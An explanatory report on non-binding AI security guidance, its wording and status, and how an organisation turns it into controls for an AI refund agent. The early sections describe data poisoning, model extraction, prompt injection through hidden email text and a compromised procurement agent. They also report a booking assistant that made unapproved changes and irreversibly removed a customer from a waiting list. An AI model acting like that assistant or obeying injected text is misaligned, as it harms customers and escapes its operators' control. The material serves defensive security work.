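# How organisations use non-binding security guidance for AI systems

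## What AI security guidance is and who writes it

AI security guidance is published advice on protecting systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) from attack and misuse. National cyber security agencies write many of the best-known documents, often jointly, and standards bodies and industry groups write others. The advice is non-binding, so an organisation faces no penalty under the document itself for ignoring it. Most of the advice consists of controls, which are technical or organisational measures that reduce a security risk, such as restricting who may log in to a server or recording where training data came from. Some of the advice is for companies that build AI systems, and some is for the far larger group of organisations that buy and run them.

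Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in November 2023. Seventeen outside organisations contributed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies whose products the advice concerns helped prepare it. CISA stressed at the launch that the Guidelines apply to all types of AI systems, not only the most advanced models.

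### What can go wrong with an AI system

An AI system is software running on computers and networks, so a stolen password or an unpatched server endangers it as it would any other system. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from four other countries, therefore advises organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. Those frameworks do not fully cover machine learning, however. A programmer writes the rules of a conventional program and can read them to find and correct a fault, but a machine-learning model takes its behaviour from patterns in data, and usually no single line of code shows an engineer why it produced a given answer.

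An attacker who can influence the data can therefore influence the system. In data poisoning, someone adds malicious examples to a model's training data, or alters existing examples, so that the model produces wrong or harmful outputs. The Australian Signals Directorate, in separate advice for organisations that use AI, points out that an attacker may not need to break into any system, because the developer may have collected the data from a source that was already bad. Attackers can also poison a model through user feedback if the model continues to learn from it. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if they discover it at all.

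Attackers may also want to steal a model. They can copy its files, as with any software, but a competitor without access to the files can still send the model many questions and use the answers to build an approximate replica. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an insurer that has paid for a model to produce quotes, and a rival that queries it repeatedly to build its own. Attackers can also extract training data by querying a model. In November 2023 researchers reported that when they prompted ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it released memorised training data, including personal information, at a much higher rate than in normal use.

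Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, receive their operator's instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between the two. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in a web page, document or email, and the model may carry them out. *Careful adoption* describes a phishing email targeting an AI system that monitors an inbox. Hidden text in the email is meant to make the system download malware.

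The resulting damage depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that only answers questions may give a bad answer. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions through tools with limited human direction, so it may also send an email or make a payment that it shouldn't. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an organisation uses an agent to approve procurement. For convenience, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. In the audit logs, these actions look like the trusted agent's normal work, so the organisation detects the attack late.

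Agents can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking them. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. US agencies now classify such events separately as "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. This definition excludes prompt injection, because the agent is then following an attacker's instructions.

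The definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. In recent US security documents, "super intelligence" (SI) means the same technology as "artificial intelligence". President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the old term with the new one on 29 September 2026, though some still write "AI". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*. AI developers typically use the new term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST (2026) also uses it for existing technology in the November draft of its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which concentrates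 on agents.

### Guidance, codes, standards, certification and regulation

People in the field often use "guidance" for documents of quite different status. In the narrow sense, guidance is only advice. In the joint Guidelines of November 2023, for example, the agencies suggest things to consider at each stage of a system's life, from design to operation, and acknowledge that not every suggestion will apply to every organisation.

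A code of practice is closer to a rulebook. The UK government's Code lists thirteen principles and divides each into numbered provisions, which are marked as requirements or recommendations. It also names the kind of organisation primarily responsible for each principle. A company can go through the provisions and record which ones it has met. The Code as a whole is voluntary, so companies are free not to meet even the provisions marked as requirements.

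A technical standard may contain much the same text as other guidance, but a recognised standards body adopts it under formal rules and gives it a number that contracts and laws can cite. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), has the same thirteen principles as the UK Code, from which it was developed. National standards bodies approved it, as Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* notes, and ETSI then adopted it on 8 December 2025. ETSI set 30 September 2026 as the date for withdrawing any conflicting national standard. The "baseline" in the title is a minimum set of controls expected of every organisation in scope, and an organisation with more to lose would normally add to it.

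Certification is an outside auditor's confirmation that an organisation meets a standard. For AI, the usual example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 on how an organisation manages its AI. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), an accredited body carries out the audit, the certificate typically lasts three years, and surveillance audits take place annually. The auditor looks at policies, responsibilities and risk assessments across the organisation, so the certificate is not a security test of any particular chatbot.

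Only regulation is compulsory. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements, including for cyber security, for "high-risk" systems such as those that assess creditworthiness or sort job applicants. Dhiman recounts that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these requirements to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety law already covers. At the end of 2026, an organisation securing such a system will therefore find detailed instructions mostly in non-binding documents.

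### The main documents

Some documents that organisations use for AI security also cover other topics. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, covers trustworthiness in general. Security and resilience together make up one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as fairness and privacy. The framework describes outcomes to reach and leaves the choice of measures to the organisation. NIST offers no certification against it.

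The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) pairs government guidelines with a longer Companion Guide, a collection of practical measures that the agency gathered with practitioners from industry and academia. The Companion Guide refers readers to lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of software security specialists. OWASP is known for its "Top 10" lists of the most serious risks in a given type of software, and it now has such lists for machine learning and generative AI.

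A fairly small group of people writes these documents. According to *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that accompanies the UK government's Code, the responsible ministry commissioned the Code's implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's list for applications built on language models. ETSI then based its own work on the UK Code and guide. Two documents may therefore agree because one is based on the other, so a reader should be slow to treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

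The two newest documents in the table concern agents. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, whose main recommendations include limiting agents' access. The Key Practices, which NIST wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency, followed in October. They are ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents in which an AI system does not act as intended or authorised.

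| Document | Date | Issuer | Main audience | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | NIST | Organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI | Voluntary framework |
| Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | November 2023 | UK National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and partner agencies | Providers of AI systems | Non-binding guidance |
| OWASP Top 10 lists for machine learning and generative AI | In use by October 2024 | OWASP | Developers and security staff | Non-binding industry lists |
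| Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems | October 2024 | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Owners of AI systems | Non-binding guidance |
| AI Cyber Security Code of Practice | January 2025 | UK government | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Voluntary code |
| EN 304 223 | December 2025 | ETSI | Organisations in the AI supply chain | European standard, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
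| Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services | May 2026 | Australian Signals Directorate with US, Canadian, New Zealand and UK agencies | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Non-binding guidance |
| Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response | October 2026 | NIST, National Security Agency and CISA | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Voluntary practices |

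### Who the readers are

Developers create or adapt AI models and the systems around them. Deployers, whom the UK government calls system operators, run a system in their own organisation. Buyers choose and contract for systems made by others. Security suppliers sell testing, monitoring and protective tools to the other groups. One organisation often has several of these roles. A bank that trains its own fraud-detection model and then runs it would be both developer and system operator under the UK Code.

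The same recommendation means different work for developers, deployers, buyers and security suppliers. In the UK Code, for example, the government expects developers to document how they obtained training data from public sources, ideally with the web address of each page and the date they collected it. This is an engineering task that developers have to start before training, because the record is hard to reconstruct afterwards. If someone later reports that a website carried poisoned data, the developer can check whether that site is in the training set. A deployer never handled the data, so it can't create this record, but it can ask for the documentation, which the Code encourages developers to share with it. A buyer can ask vendors about the documentation before signing a contract, and a security supplier may see an opportunity to sell a related service.

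The joint Guidelines from the UK National Cyber Security Centre and its partners place most of the responsibility for security on the provider of an AI component, on the grounds that users seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge its risks. The provider should therefore build in protections where it can and make the most secure setting the default. Where a risk remains, it should tell customers what they are accepting and how to use the component safely. This is sensible, but it gives deployers little to do beyond choosing a good provider.

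The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote their advice for organisations that use AI, and they refer developers to the joint Guidelines. Much of the advice consists of questions that an organisation can ask itself or a vendor, such as whether the vendor will use the organisation's inputs to retrain its model, what happens to the organisation's data when the contract ends, and who is responsible for what if there is an incident. An organisation with no machine-learning staff can get answers to these questions, but it could hardly follow advice on hardening a model during training.

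Some organisations fall outside a document's scope. The UK government did not design its Code for academics who build AI systems only for research. It also considers vendors that sell models without developing or deploying them unlikely to be in scope, and refers them to its codes on software and cyber governance instead. The Key Practices are for a narrower audience of organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, although NIST says the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

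Different parts of a general guidance document are useful to different readers. In *Careful adoption*, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A water company considering an agent can apply that advice at once by deciding which tasks the agent will not do. A firm that sells agents has less use for the advice because its customers choose the tasks. It will learn more from the agencies' account of design faults, such as a system that checks an agent's permissions only at start-up and relies on that result for every later action.

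## What "voluntary", "informational" and "non-exhaustive" mean in these documents

Issuers of AI security guidance usually state its status in the opening pages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) has the fullest statement, describing the accompanying Companion Guide as "not mandatory, prescriptive, or exhaustive". This means that organisations do not have to use the Companion Guide, that those using it can choose among its measures, and that it may not list every measure they need.

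The Guidelines are not mandatory either. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's press release, *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), states that organisations adopting the Guidelines "can ensure that their systems are secure by design". The Guidelines themselves make a weaker claim. They recommend a four-step risk assessment that ends with the organisation evaluating the risk that remains after it has put its chosen measures in place.

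The UK government calls its Code of Practice voluntary, yet most provisions contain the word "shall". It uses "not an exhaustive list" only for the related standards and publications it cites beside each principle. It describes the provisions as "baseline" requirements, and in one of them it warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation has applied controls.

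The ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) are also voluntary. The US agencies expect new technical solutions to change the details of how organisations carry out the practices. They list topics left for future work, including severity scores for incidents.

OWASP's "Top 10" lists are selections, as their title indicates. The OWASP AI Exchange, a collection of threats and controls more than 300 pages long, includes a procedure for choosing among them. An organisation identifies its risks, estimates their likelihood and impact, selects controls and then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An organisation that follows this procedure will normally apply only some of the controls.

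An "informational" document is meant to inform a decision that the reader still has to make. Late in 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency consulted on an addendum about AI agents to its existing guidance. In its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG) welcomed the agency's confirmation that the addendum was an "informational supplement" and not a mandatory document.

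### Binding, specific, complete

These statements concern whether a document binds anyone, how specific it is, and whether its issuer claims it is complete. Readers easily confuse these properties. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, lists the UK Code as "not yet enacted", as if it were a pending bill. The summary in AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also uses the verbs "requires", "mandates" and "demands". A second editor had not yet reviewed that summary, but anyone who reads "shall" in the Code without its definitions could make the same mistake.

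| Document | Does it bind? | How specific is it? | Does the issuer claim it is complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, though the requirements for high-risk systems are postponed | Mostly general duties, such as risk management and human oversight | No; providers have to manage the risks of their own systems |
| UK Code of Practice | No | Mixed | No; it is a baseline |
| Singapore's Companion Guide | No | Practical measures, offered as options | No, and the agency states this expressly |
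| US Key Practices | No | Mixed, with some exact technical measures | No; the agencies name gaps for future work |

The AI Act and the Key Practices are nearly opposite in legal force and specificity. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, points out that the Act imposes legal duties but does not define a procedure for computing whether a particular system may operate in a particular place. The US agencies can't oblige anyone to follow the Key Practices, but they advise a strict allowlist, which limits an agent to approved network addresses, and a monitored gateway for any network access it needs. A few lines later, they advise organisations to "abide by good engineering practices" without naming any. Readers therefore have to judge line by line how specific a document is.

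The Companion Guide is "not prescriptive" in that the agency leaves the choice of measures to the organisation. The measures themselves are practical, and some are specific enough for an engineer to start on directly.

A document can aim to be complete without binding anyone. The table doesn't show this, because none of the four issuers claims to have covered every risk, but the guide that accompanies the UK Code provides an example. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos lists common attacks and refers readers who want "complete taxonomies" to the OWASP AI Exchange, NIST's catalogue of attacks and MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems. All three are voluntary to use. Sotiropoulos adds that new threats will emerge, so a catalogue can only be complete as of a certain date.

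Some people want guidance to be both specific and voluntary. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that NIST create voluntary frameworks with "concrete technical guidance" for protecting AI systems throughout development. AmChamSG asked Singapore's agency for more detail in several places and warned against "overly prescriptive mandates" in the same letter. These positions are consistent because a company may want to know exactly what good practice is and still want to decide for itself whether to follow it.

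### "Shall", "should", "may" and "can"

Standards bodies give a few common verbs fixed meanings so that readers can tell a requirement from advice. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) reserves "shall" for requirements that a user has to follow strictly to conform. IEEE's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* keeps "must" for unavoidable situations and "will" for statements of fact, so neither word marks a requirement.

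"Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility. The Linux Foundation's *Definitions* reproduces these meanings from the 2001 standards-drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In a later edition, ISO/IEC (2004) told drafters not to write "can" where they meant "may".

| Verb | Usual meaning in standards | Meaning in the UK Code |
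|---|---|---|
| Shall | Requirement | Requirement "for the voluntary Code" |
| Should | Recommendation | Recommendation |
| May | Permission | Possibility or ability |
| Can | Possibility or ability | No definition |

The UK government thus gives "may" the usual definition of "can". In one provision, developers "may" give operators and users the log of changes to a system's prompts. A standards drafter would read that as permission. The difference hardly matters in a voluntary code, since developers don't need the government's permission to share a log, but it could matter in a contract that copied the sentence. Readers who move from the Code to the European standard based on it should check the clause on modal verbs before the standard's introduction (ETSI, 2025).

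A single provision of the Code can contain both a requirement and a recommendation. A company that works with an external provider "shall" carry out a due diligence assessment and "should" ensure that the provider adheres to the Code. The company has to assess the provider to meet the requirement, but it can still hire one that doesn't follow the Code.

The choice between "shall" and "should" is a poor guide to how much a measure matters for security. Under the Code, operators "shall" log system and user actions, but they only "should" analyse those logs. An operator that never analysed its logs would still meet the logging requirement, but it could miss an attack recorded in them.

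The verbs also reflect negotiation. According to the UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), officials changed several of them after a public consultation. They lowered the provision on being able to restore a system to a known good state from "shall" to "should", and raised the one on publishing cryptographic hashes, which let customers check that nobody has altered a model's files, from "should" to "shall". Sharing design documentation with operators became a "should" because some developers might find it complicated. The response also reports that a provision on continuous monitoring was raised to "shall", but the published Code still has "should". A company that wants to claim adherence should therefore work from the Code itself rather than a summary, even an official one.

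The US agencies wrote the Key Practices mostly as commands, for example to run drills and limit an agent's access. In its drafting advice, ISO reserves the imperative for instructions, such as steps in a procedure, and uses "should" for recommendations. A reader used to standards could therefore think the Key Practices are stricter than they are. Unlike "shall" and "should", the commands also do not separate essential measures from desirable ones, so an organisation that cannot do everything has to set its own priorities.

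Standards bodies also distinguish normative text, which contains the provisions used to judge whether an organisation conforms, from informative text, such as background and examples, which helps readers understand or apply those provisions. An organisation can ignore informative text and still conform. ETSI divides its references in the same way. Readers need the normative references to apply the text, while the informative ones provide further help. The UK Code and its implementation guide have a similar relationship. The Code contains the provisions, and the guide (Sotiropoulos) gives examples of how to meet them and states that other solutions are acceptable.

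### What "shall" means when nobody is obliged

In a voluntary document, "shall" sets a condition for claiming conformity. A company can truthfully tell a customer that it adheres to the UK Code only if it meets every applicable "shall" provision. The UK government says in a footnote to its consultation response that it expects organisations seeking to adhere to the Code to meet at least all of the "shall" requirements.

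The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's European standard lists no associated directive or regulation, so "shall" in the standard also means "required in order to conform", unless a law or contract makes compliance mandatory.

The implementation guide may be stricter. Sotiropoulos writes that organisations are expected to follow the Code's "recommendations" unless the type of model makes them inapplicable. If "recommendations" means the same here as in the Code, a company would need a reason to skip a "should" as well. A buyer told that a supplier "follows the Code" could reasonably ask whether this covers only the requirements or also the recommendations.

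The buyer should also ask how the supplier knows that it conforms. Sotiropoulos left out methods for verifying conformity, reasoning that standards bodies have a separate process for writing them and that the assurance and certification sector has a role. A company using only the Code and the guide has to assess itself, and two companies could reach different conclusions about the same practice.

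Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, warn that after an accident or dispute, judges and contract partners may conclude that an organisation knew of a standard's optional content and had to follow it. They advise standards committees to decide clearly whether something is a requirement and, if it isn't, to consider leaving it out. That would make documents clearer, but AI security guidance would lose much of its useful advice if issuers kept only what they were prepared to require.

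### What follows from an incomplete list

"Non-exhaustive" can apply to solutions or to the whole list of risks and measures. Sotiropoulos applies it to solutions. His examples are only some of the ways to meet a provision, so an organisation is free to find another. Singapore's agency applies the word to the Companion Guide as a whole, which means the guide may be missing relevant risks or measures.

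The absence of a measure from a non-exhaustive document doesn't show that the measure is unnecessary. The draft UK Code that went to consultation in May 2024 had twelve principles, none of them on the end of a system's life. Half of the 100 people and organisations that answered a question about gaps thought the Code should include something more, and some of them mentioned end of life. The UK government then added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models. Discarding a server full of training data was as risky before the government added that principle as it was afterwards.

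Following every item on the list does not show that a system is secure. The list may omit a measure that would have stopped an attack, or the organisation may have carried out a listed measure badly. An organisation can therefore have a perfect compliance score but low coverage, meaning that the document addresses only a small share of its relevant risks.

An incomplete list can still be a sound minimum, provided each item is worth doing for the organisations in scope, whatever else they may need. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the body's AI standard as setting "minimum security requirements". The UK Code's requirement for an inventory of AI assets is a good candidate for such a minimum, because a company can hardly protect a model or dataset it has forgotten it owns.

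A breach at an organisation that met a baseline is not enough reason to reject the baseline. The breach might mean that an item doesn't work, but it might equally have come through a weakness the baseline never covered. A better criticism would be that some items are useless or don't fit the organisations in scope. The UK government concedes a little of the second point by noting that some of its provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models.

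### Why issuers write this way

Issuers most often give the speed of change as their reason. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore calls its two documents "living resources" on its web page and promises to update them. The UK government moved the content of a provision on staff awareness from the draft Code to the implementation guide so that the Code would stay relevant as technology changed. It also removed fixed time periods for training. The Code can now stay stable for longer because the detail is in a document that is easier to revise.

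Some guidance is kept general because experts have not yet agreed on a method to prescribe. The draft Code had four detailed provisions on security testing. Some respondents objected that these were too prescriptive when there was no agreed international framework for red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). The government cut the four provisions to two, which call for operators to test their systems before deployment and recommend independent testers.

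The organisations that read this guidance also differ widely. Sotiropoulos's scenarios for the implementation guide include a small shop with a customer chatbot, a hospital that offers general health advice, a fraud-detection company, a developer of large language models and a rural organisation that advises farmers on pests. The Code requires developers to keep separate environments for developing and tuning models. This requirement is central for the language-model developer, but the shop rents its model and may never tune it. Singapore's agency likewise writes that there is "no one-size-fits-all solution", so it asks organisations to start with a risk assessment.

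Some issuers, such as OWASP and ETSI, cannot pass laws and so could not impose duties. The UK government, by contrast, could have proposed legislation to make the Code compulsory, and some respondents wanted it to do so immediately. It chose a voluntary code and a global standard, citing the 80% of respondents who supported that plan. At the time, it intended to place binding requirements only on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems.

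### The complaint that the wording is too vague

The UK consultation gives some idea of how common this complaint is. When asked whether the draft Code had enough detail to improve the security of AI, 45% of 107 respondents said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. The UK government called that 45% a majority, which is correct only if the undecided are left out. Among those who said yes and commented further, the most common request was still for more detail. The government declined to add sub-provisions to the Code because it "did not want to make it prescriptive", and commissioned the implementation guide instead.

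The guide addresses part of the complaint. Under the Code, for instance, organisations should do several things "regularly", which is too vague for a manager to schedule. Sotiropoulos explains that the frequency depends on the risk, from continuous, daily or weekly action in high-risk cases to quarterly or annual action in low-risk ones. A team can draw up a schedule from that, although it still has to decide how risky its system is.

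Other words are harder to define. Singapore's draft addendum on agents called for "adequate" human oversight, and AmChamSG asked how a company should determine what is adequate when an agent's decision is irreversible, and how people can oversee agents that decide so quickly. The chamber also asked for help with taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system to see which actions it could influence. Its members wanted to know how to do this without building expensive new systems, and how much weight to give it relative to other controls. An issuer could answer such questions with worked examples and keep the document voluntary, but it could hardly set one number for every company, because a payment agent and a meeting scheduler need different oversight.

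Saparning makes the more fundamental objection that an organisation can follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework completely and still not know whether its system is safe enough to deploy in a hospital or a power grid, because the framework contains no thresholds or decision rules. He proposes to score each deployment on five dimensions, including risk and human control, and to approve it only if every score reaches a threshold that depends on the country and the field of use. This would give a definite answer, but somebody would first have to choose the thresholds, using the same judgement about acceptable risk that NIST leaves to the organisation. Saparning's criticism of the framework's limits is fair. Whether a regulator or the organisation should decide what risk is acceptable is a separate question, and for a hospital there is a good case for the regulator.

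Disclaimers also protect the issuer. If an organisation follows the guidance and an attacker still gets in, the issuer can say that the guidance never claimed to be complete and that the organisation chose its own measures. It is reasonable to be suspicious of this, but dropping the disclaimer would make a false promise, since nobody can list attacks that have not been invented yet. It is more useful to check whether the issuer keeps updating its guidance, as the disclaimer implies it should. Singapore's agency promised updates in October 2024, and by the end of 2025 it had released a draft addendum on agents for comment. AmChamSG praised the draft's practical scenarios and case studies but asked for more.

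## How an organisation turns a recommendation into a working control

A recommendation to give an AI agent only the access it needs does not restrict the agent until someone decides what access that is and configures the software to match. The work before and after that decision is mostly ordinary management. The order below is common practice, though no issuer of guidance requires it, and organisations often go back a step when they discover something new.

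| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Choose documents | The planned use of AI, the organisation's role, its legal and contractual duties | A short list of documents, with editions |
| List AI systems | Purchase records, software accounts, conversations with staff | An inventory of systems, data, tools and credentials |
| Decide what applies | The documents and the inventory | A decision on each recommendation |
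| Compare practice with target | Current settings and the recommendations that apply | A list of gaps in order of priority |
| Write the control | One gap | A rule that software or a named person can carry out |
| Name an owner | The control and the organisation chart | A person with authority to change or stop the system |
| Set the evidence | The control and its owner | Logs and tests |
| Record rejections | Every recommendation not fully adopted | Reasons, remaining risks and review dates |

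A mid-sized British retailer wants an AI agent to read customers' emails and issue refunds. It rents a language model from a supplier, and its own developers connect the model to the mailbox, the order database and the payment system. The retailer and its figures are invented for this example. The recommendation it has to apply comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, in which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to "limit privileges of AI agents to the minimum required for its task". Security specialists call this principle least privilege.

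### Choosing documents and listing systems

The retailer first has to work out which advice is meant for it. The agencies label each group of practices in *Careful adoption* with its intended audience. The design advice is mainly for developers, and the advice on deployment and operation is mainly for vendors and operators. If the retailer thought of itself only as a customer, it would skip the design advice, even though its own developers are building the connections to the payment system.

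The UK implementation guide can help the retailer write a test plan for the UK Code, and Sotiropoulos's small-shop scenario is close to the retailer's own business. But the chatbot in that scenario only recommends products and tracks orders, so the retailer also needs the advice on agents.

Organisations can easily collect too many documents at this step. Cisco (2025) describes existing frameworks as fragmented, with each covering only part of the risk. Cisco sells security products and offers its own framework as the solution, so its low ratings of other frameworks deserve some caution. The retailer would do better to work through two documents fully than to skim six.

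The organisation should also note which edition it used. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is the same joint guidance, issued in July and modified in September, but some of its wording differs from the Australian edition. The differences in the introduction are slight, but two teams using different editions could argue over a phrase that appears in only one.

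The inventory comes next. The entry for the refund agent should list the model and its supplier, the mailbox, the order data, the payment connection and every credential the agent holds. It should also cover the people who use or supervise the agent. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) argue that organisations should govern the "AI system-in-use", which includes the workflow, the supervision and the way staff rely on the tool. At the retailer, that includes the clerks who will approve larger refunds after reading the agent's summary of a complaint.

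Inventories usually fail because they miss systems that nobody reported. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with executives and managers in critical infrastructure about staff using AI tools without approval. The researchers chose interviews because they thought logs, surveys and incident data alone couldn't reveal this use. A clerk at the retailer may be pasting complaints into a personal chatbot account, and the retailer is more likely to find out if it asks without threatening to punish anyone.

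### Deciding which recommendations apply

Tailoring means selecting, dropping and adapting recommendations to fit one organisation's systems and risks. Some of the retailer's decisions are easy. The agencies recommend training agents on adversarial examples, but the retailer doesn't train its model, so it asks the supplier about it instead. The agencies also recommend requiring several agents to agree before any of them takes a riskier action. The retailer has only one agent, so this doesn't apply.

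The advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is harder to apply. Refunds involve money, and customers' emails contain personal data. In one of the agencies' own scenarios, an attacker compromises a customer-support agent and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. On a strict reading, the retailer's agent could at most draft refunds for a person to approve. The retailer decides that small refunds to the original payment card are low-risk because it can absorb the loss, and leaves all other refunds to staff. This is a defensible way to limit the financial risk, but it doesn't make the emails less sensitive, so the retailer has followed the recommendation only in part and should record this.

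A team with hundreds of items needs a quicker way to sort most of them. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026) rated every article of the AI Act as high, medium or low in relevance for a software team, where "high" meant that the team had to do something in its own development work. They rated each article on technical, legal and organisational grounds and kept the highest of the three ratings. If they remained unsure about an article, they rated it "medium" so that it stayed on the list. A retailer could sort non-binding recommendations in the same way.

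Organisations seeking certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management, or to ISO/IEC 42001 must write a statement of applicability, which is a formal tool for this step. There they list the controls they consider necessary, give their reasons, state whether they have implemented each one, and justify leaving out any control in the standard's annex. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives in the annex to ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation that doesn't want a certificate can still use the format, with one line for each of the agencies' recommendations.

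"Not applicable" is the easiest entry to write in such a statement, and people sometimes use it for measures that are merely expensive or inconvenient. The retailer should use "not applicable" only for recommendations about something it doesn't have. If it decides against a recommendation that would reduce a risk it does have, it should write "not adopted", and someone has to accept that risk.

### Comparing present practice with the target

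NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, which covers security in general, has a format for this comparison. An organisation writes a current profile, recording which of the framework's outcomes it achieves and how well. It then writes a target profile with the outcomes it wants and their priority, and turns the differences between the two into an action plan. One outcome in the 2024 version is that the organisation defines access permissions in a policy, then manages, enforces and reviews them, applying least privilege.

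In the retailer's current profile, the agent uses the customer service team's shared account, because the developers connected it that way during the pilot. It can therefore read the whole mailbox, open any order and refund up to £500 at a time. In the target profile, the agent has its own identity, access only to what one refund request requires, a lower refund limit and a credential that expires.

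A company can miss gaps like these if it only compares the guidance with its written policy. The retailer's policy, for example, already includes the words "least privilege". To find them, somebody has to log in with the agent's credential and check what it can access.

Mappings between documents can cause a similar mistake. A mapping is a table that matches the items in one document to those in another. It can save a lot of work because one piece of evidence may serve for several documents. Suppose the retailer's mapping matches the Cybersecurity Framework's outcome on access permissions with the agencies' recommendation on least privilege. The company reviews staff accounts every year, so it marks the first item as complete, and the spreadsheet automatically marks the second. Both items concern least privilege, but the review covered the access people need for their jobs, and nobody checked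 what the agent can do during one refund.

The same thing can happen with better-known documents. Dhiman warns that tables matching ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act can mislead, because the three differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they define risk. All three fit under the heading "risk management", but the ISO standard requires a process for assessing AI risks across the organisation, while the AI Act requires a risk-management system for each high-risk AI system. A table that treated these two requirements as equal would hide missing work on a particular product. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos describe a startup certified to both ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and point out that certification does not automatically make developers aware of what the law would require of each product.

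A more careful mapping has extra columns for what each item covers, how often the organisation has to act and what evidence it needs. It also records how the items are related. NIST's method for mapping documents has labels for this, which distinguish equal items from those that only overlap. The retailer would label its least-privilege row as an overlap and keep the agent on the list of gaps.

### Writing the control

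In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), Koch proposes writing every control in seven parts: who acts, what action they take, what it affects, under what condition, what the system decides, what evidence it leaves and who is accountable. The main advantage of this format is that a missing part, such as the accountable person, is easy to notice. In Koch's example, a purchasing agent needs human approval for any purchase above €5,000, a threshold the organisation sets itself rather than taking from a standard. Koch has not tested the method in real deployments.

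The retailer starts by defining the task as one refund request from one customer about one order. For the duration of that task, the agent may:

- read the email thread containing the request, and no other mail
- see the order's contents, price, delivery status and earlier refunds, but no card numbers
- refund up to £50, once per order, to the original payment method
- reply in the same thread

The system denies everything else, including changes to orders and to the agent's own permissions. The credential expires after 15 minutes or when the agent finishes, whichever comes first. A separate program matches the sender and order number before it issues the credential. If the agent chose the order itself, an attacker who controlled the agent could choose any order in the database.

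The agencies give no figure for a refund limit, so the retailer has to set one using its records. Suppose 80% of last year's refunds were for £50 or less. With a £50 limit, clerks would handle the other 20%. That limit doesn't cap the total loss, because a thousand fraudulent requests at £50 each would cost £50,000. The retailer therefore adds a daily limit of £2,000 on the agent's refunds, after which every request goes to a clerk. If nobody checked the system for three days, the agent could pay out at most £6,000.

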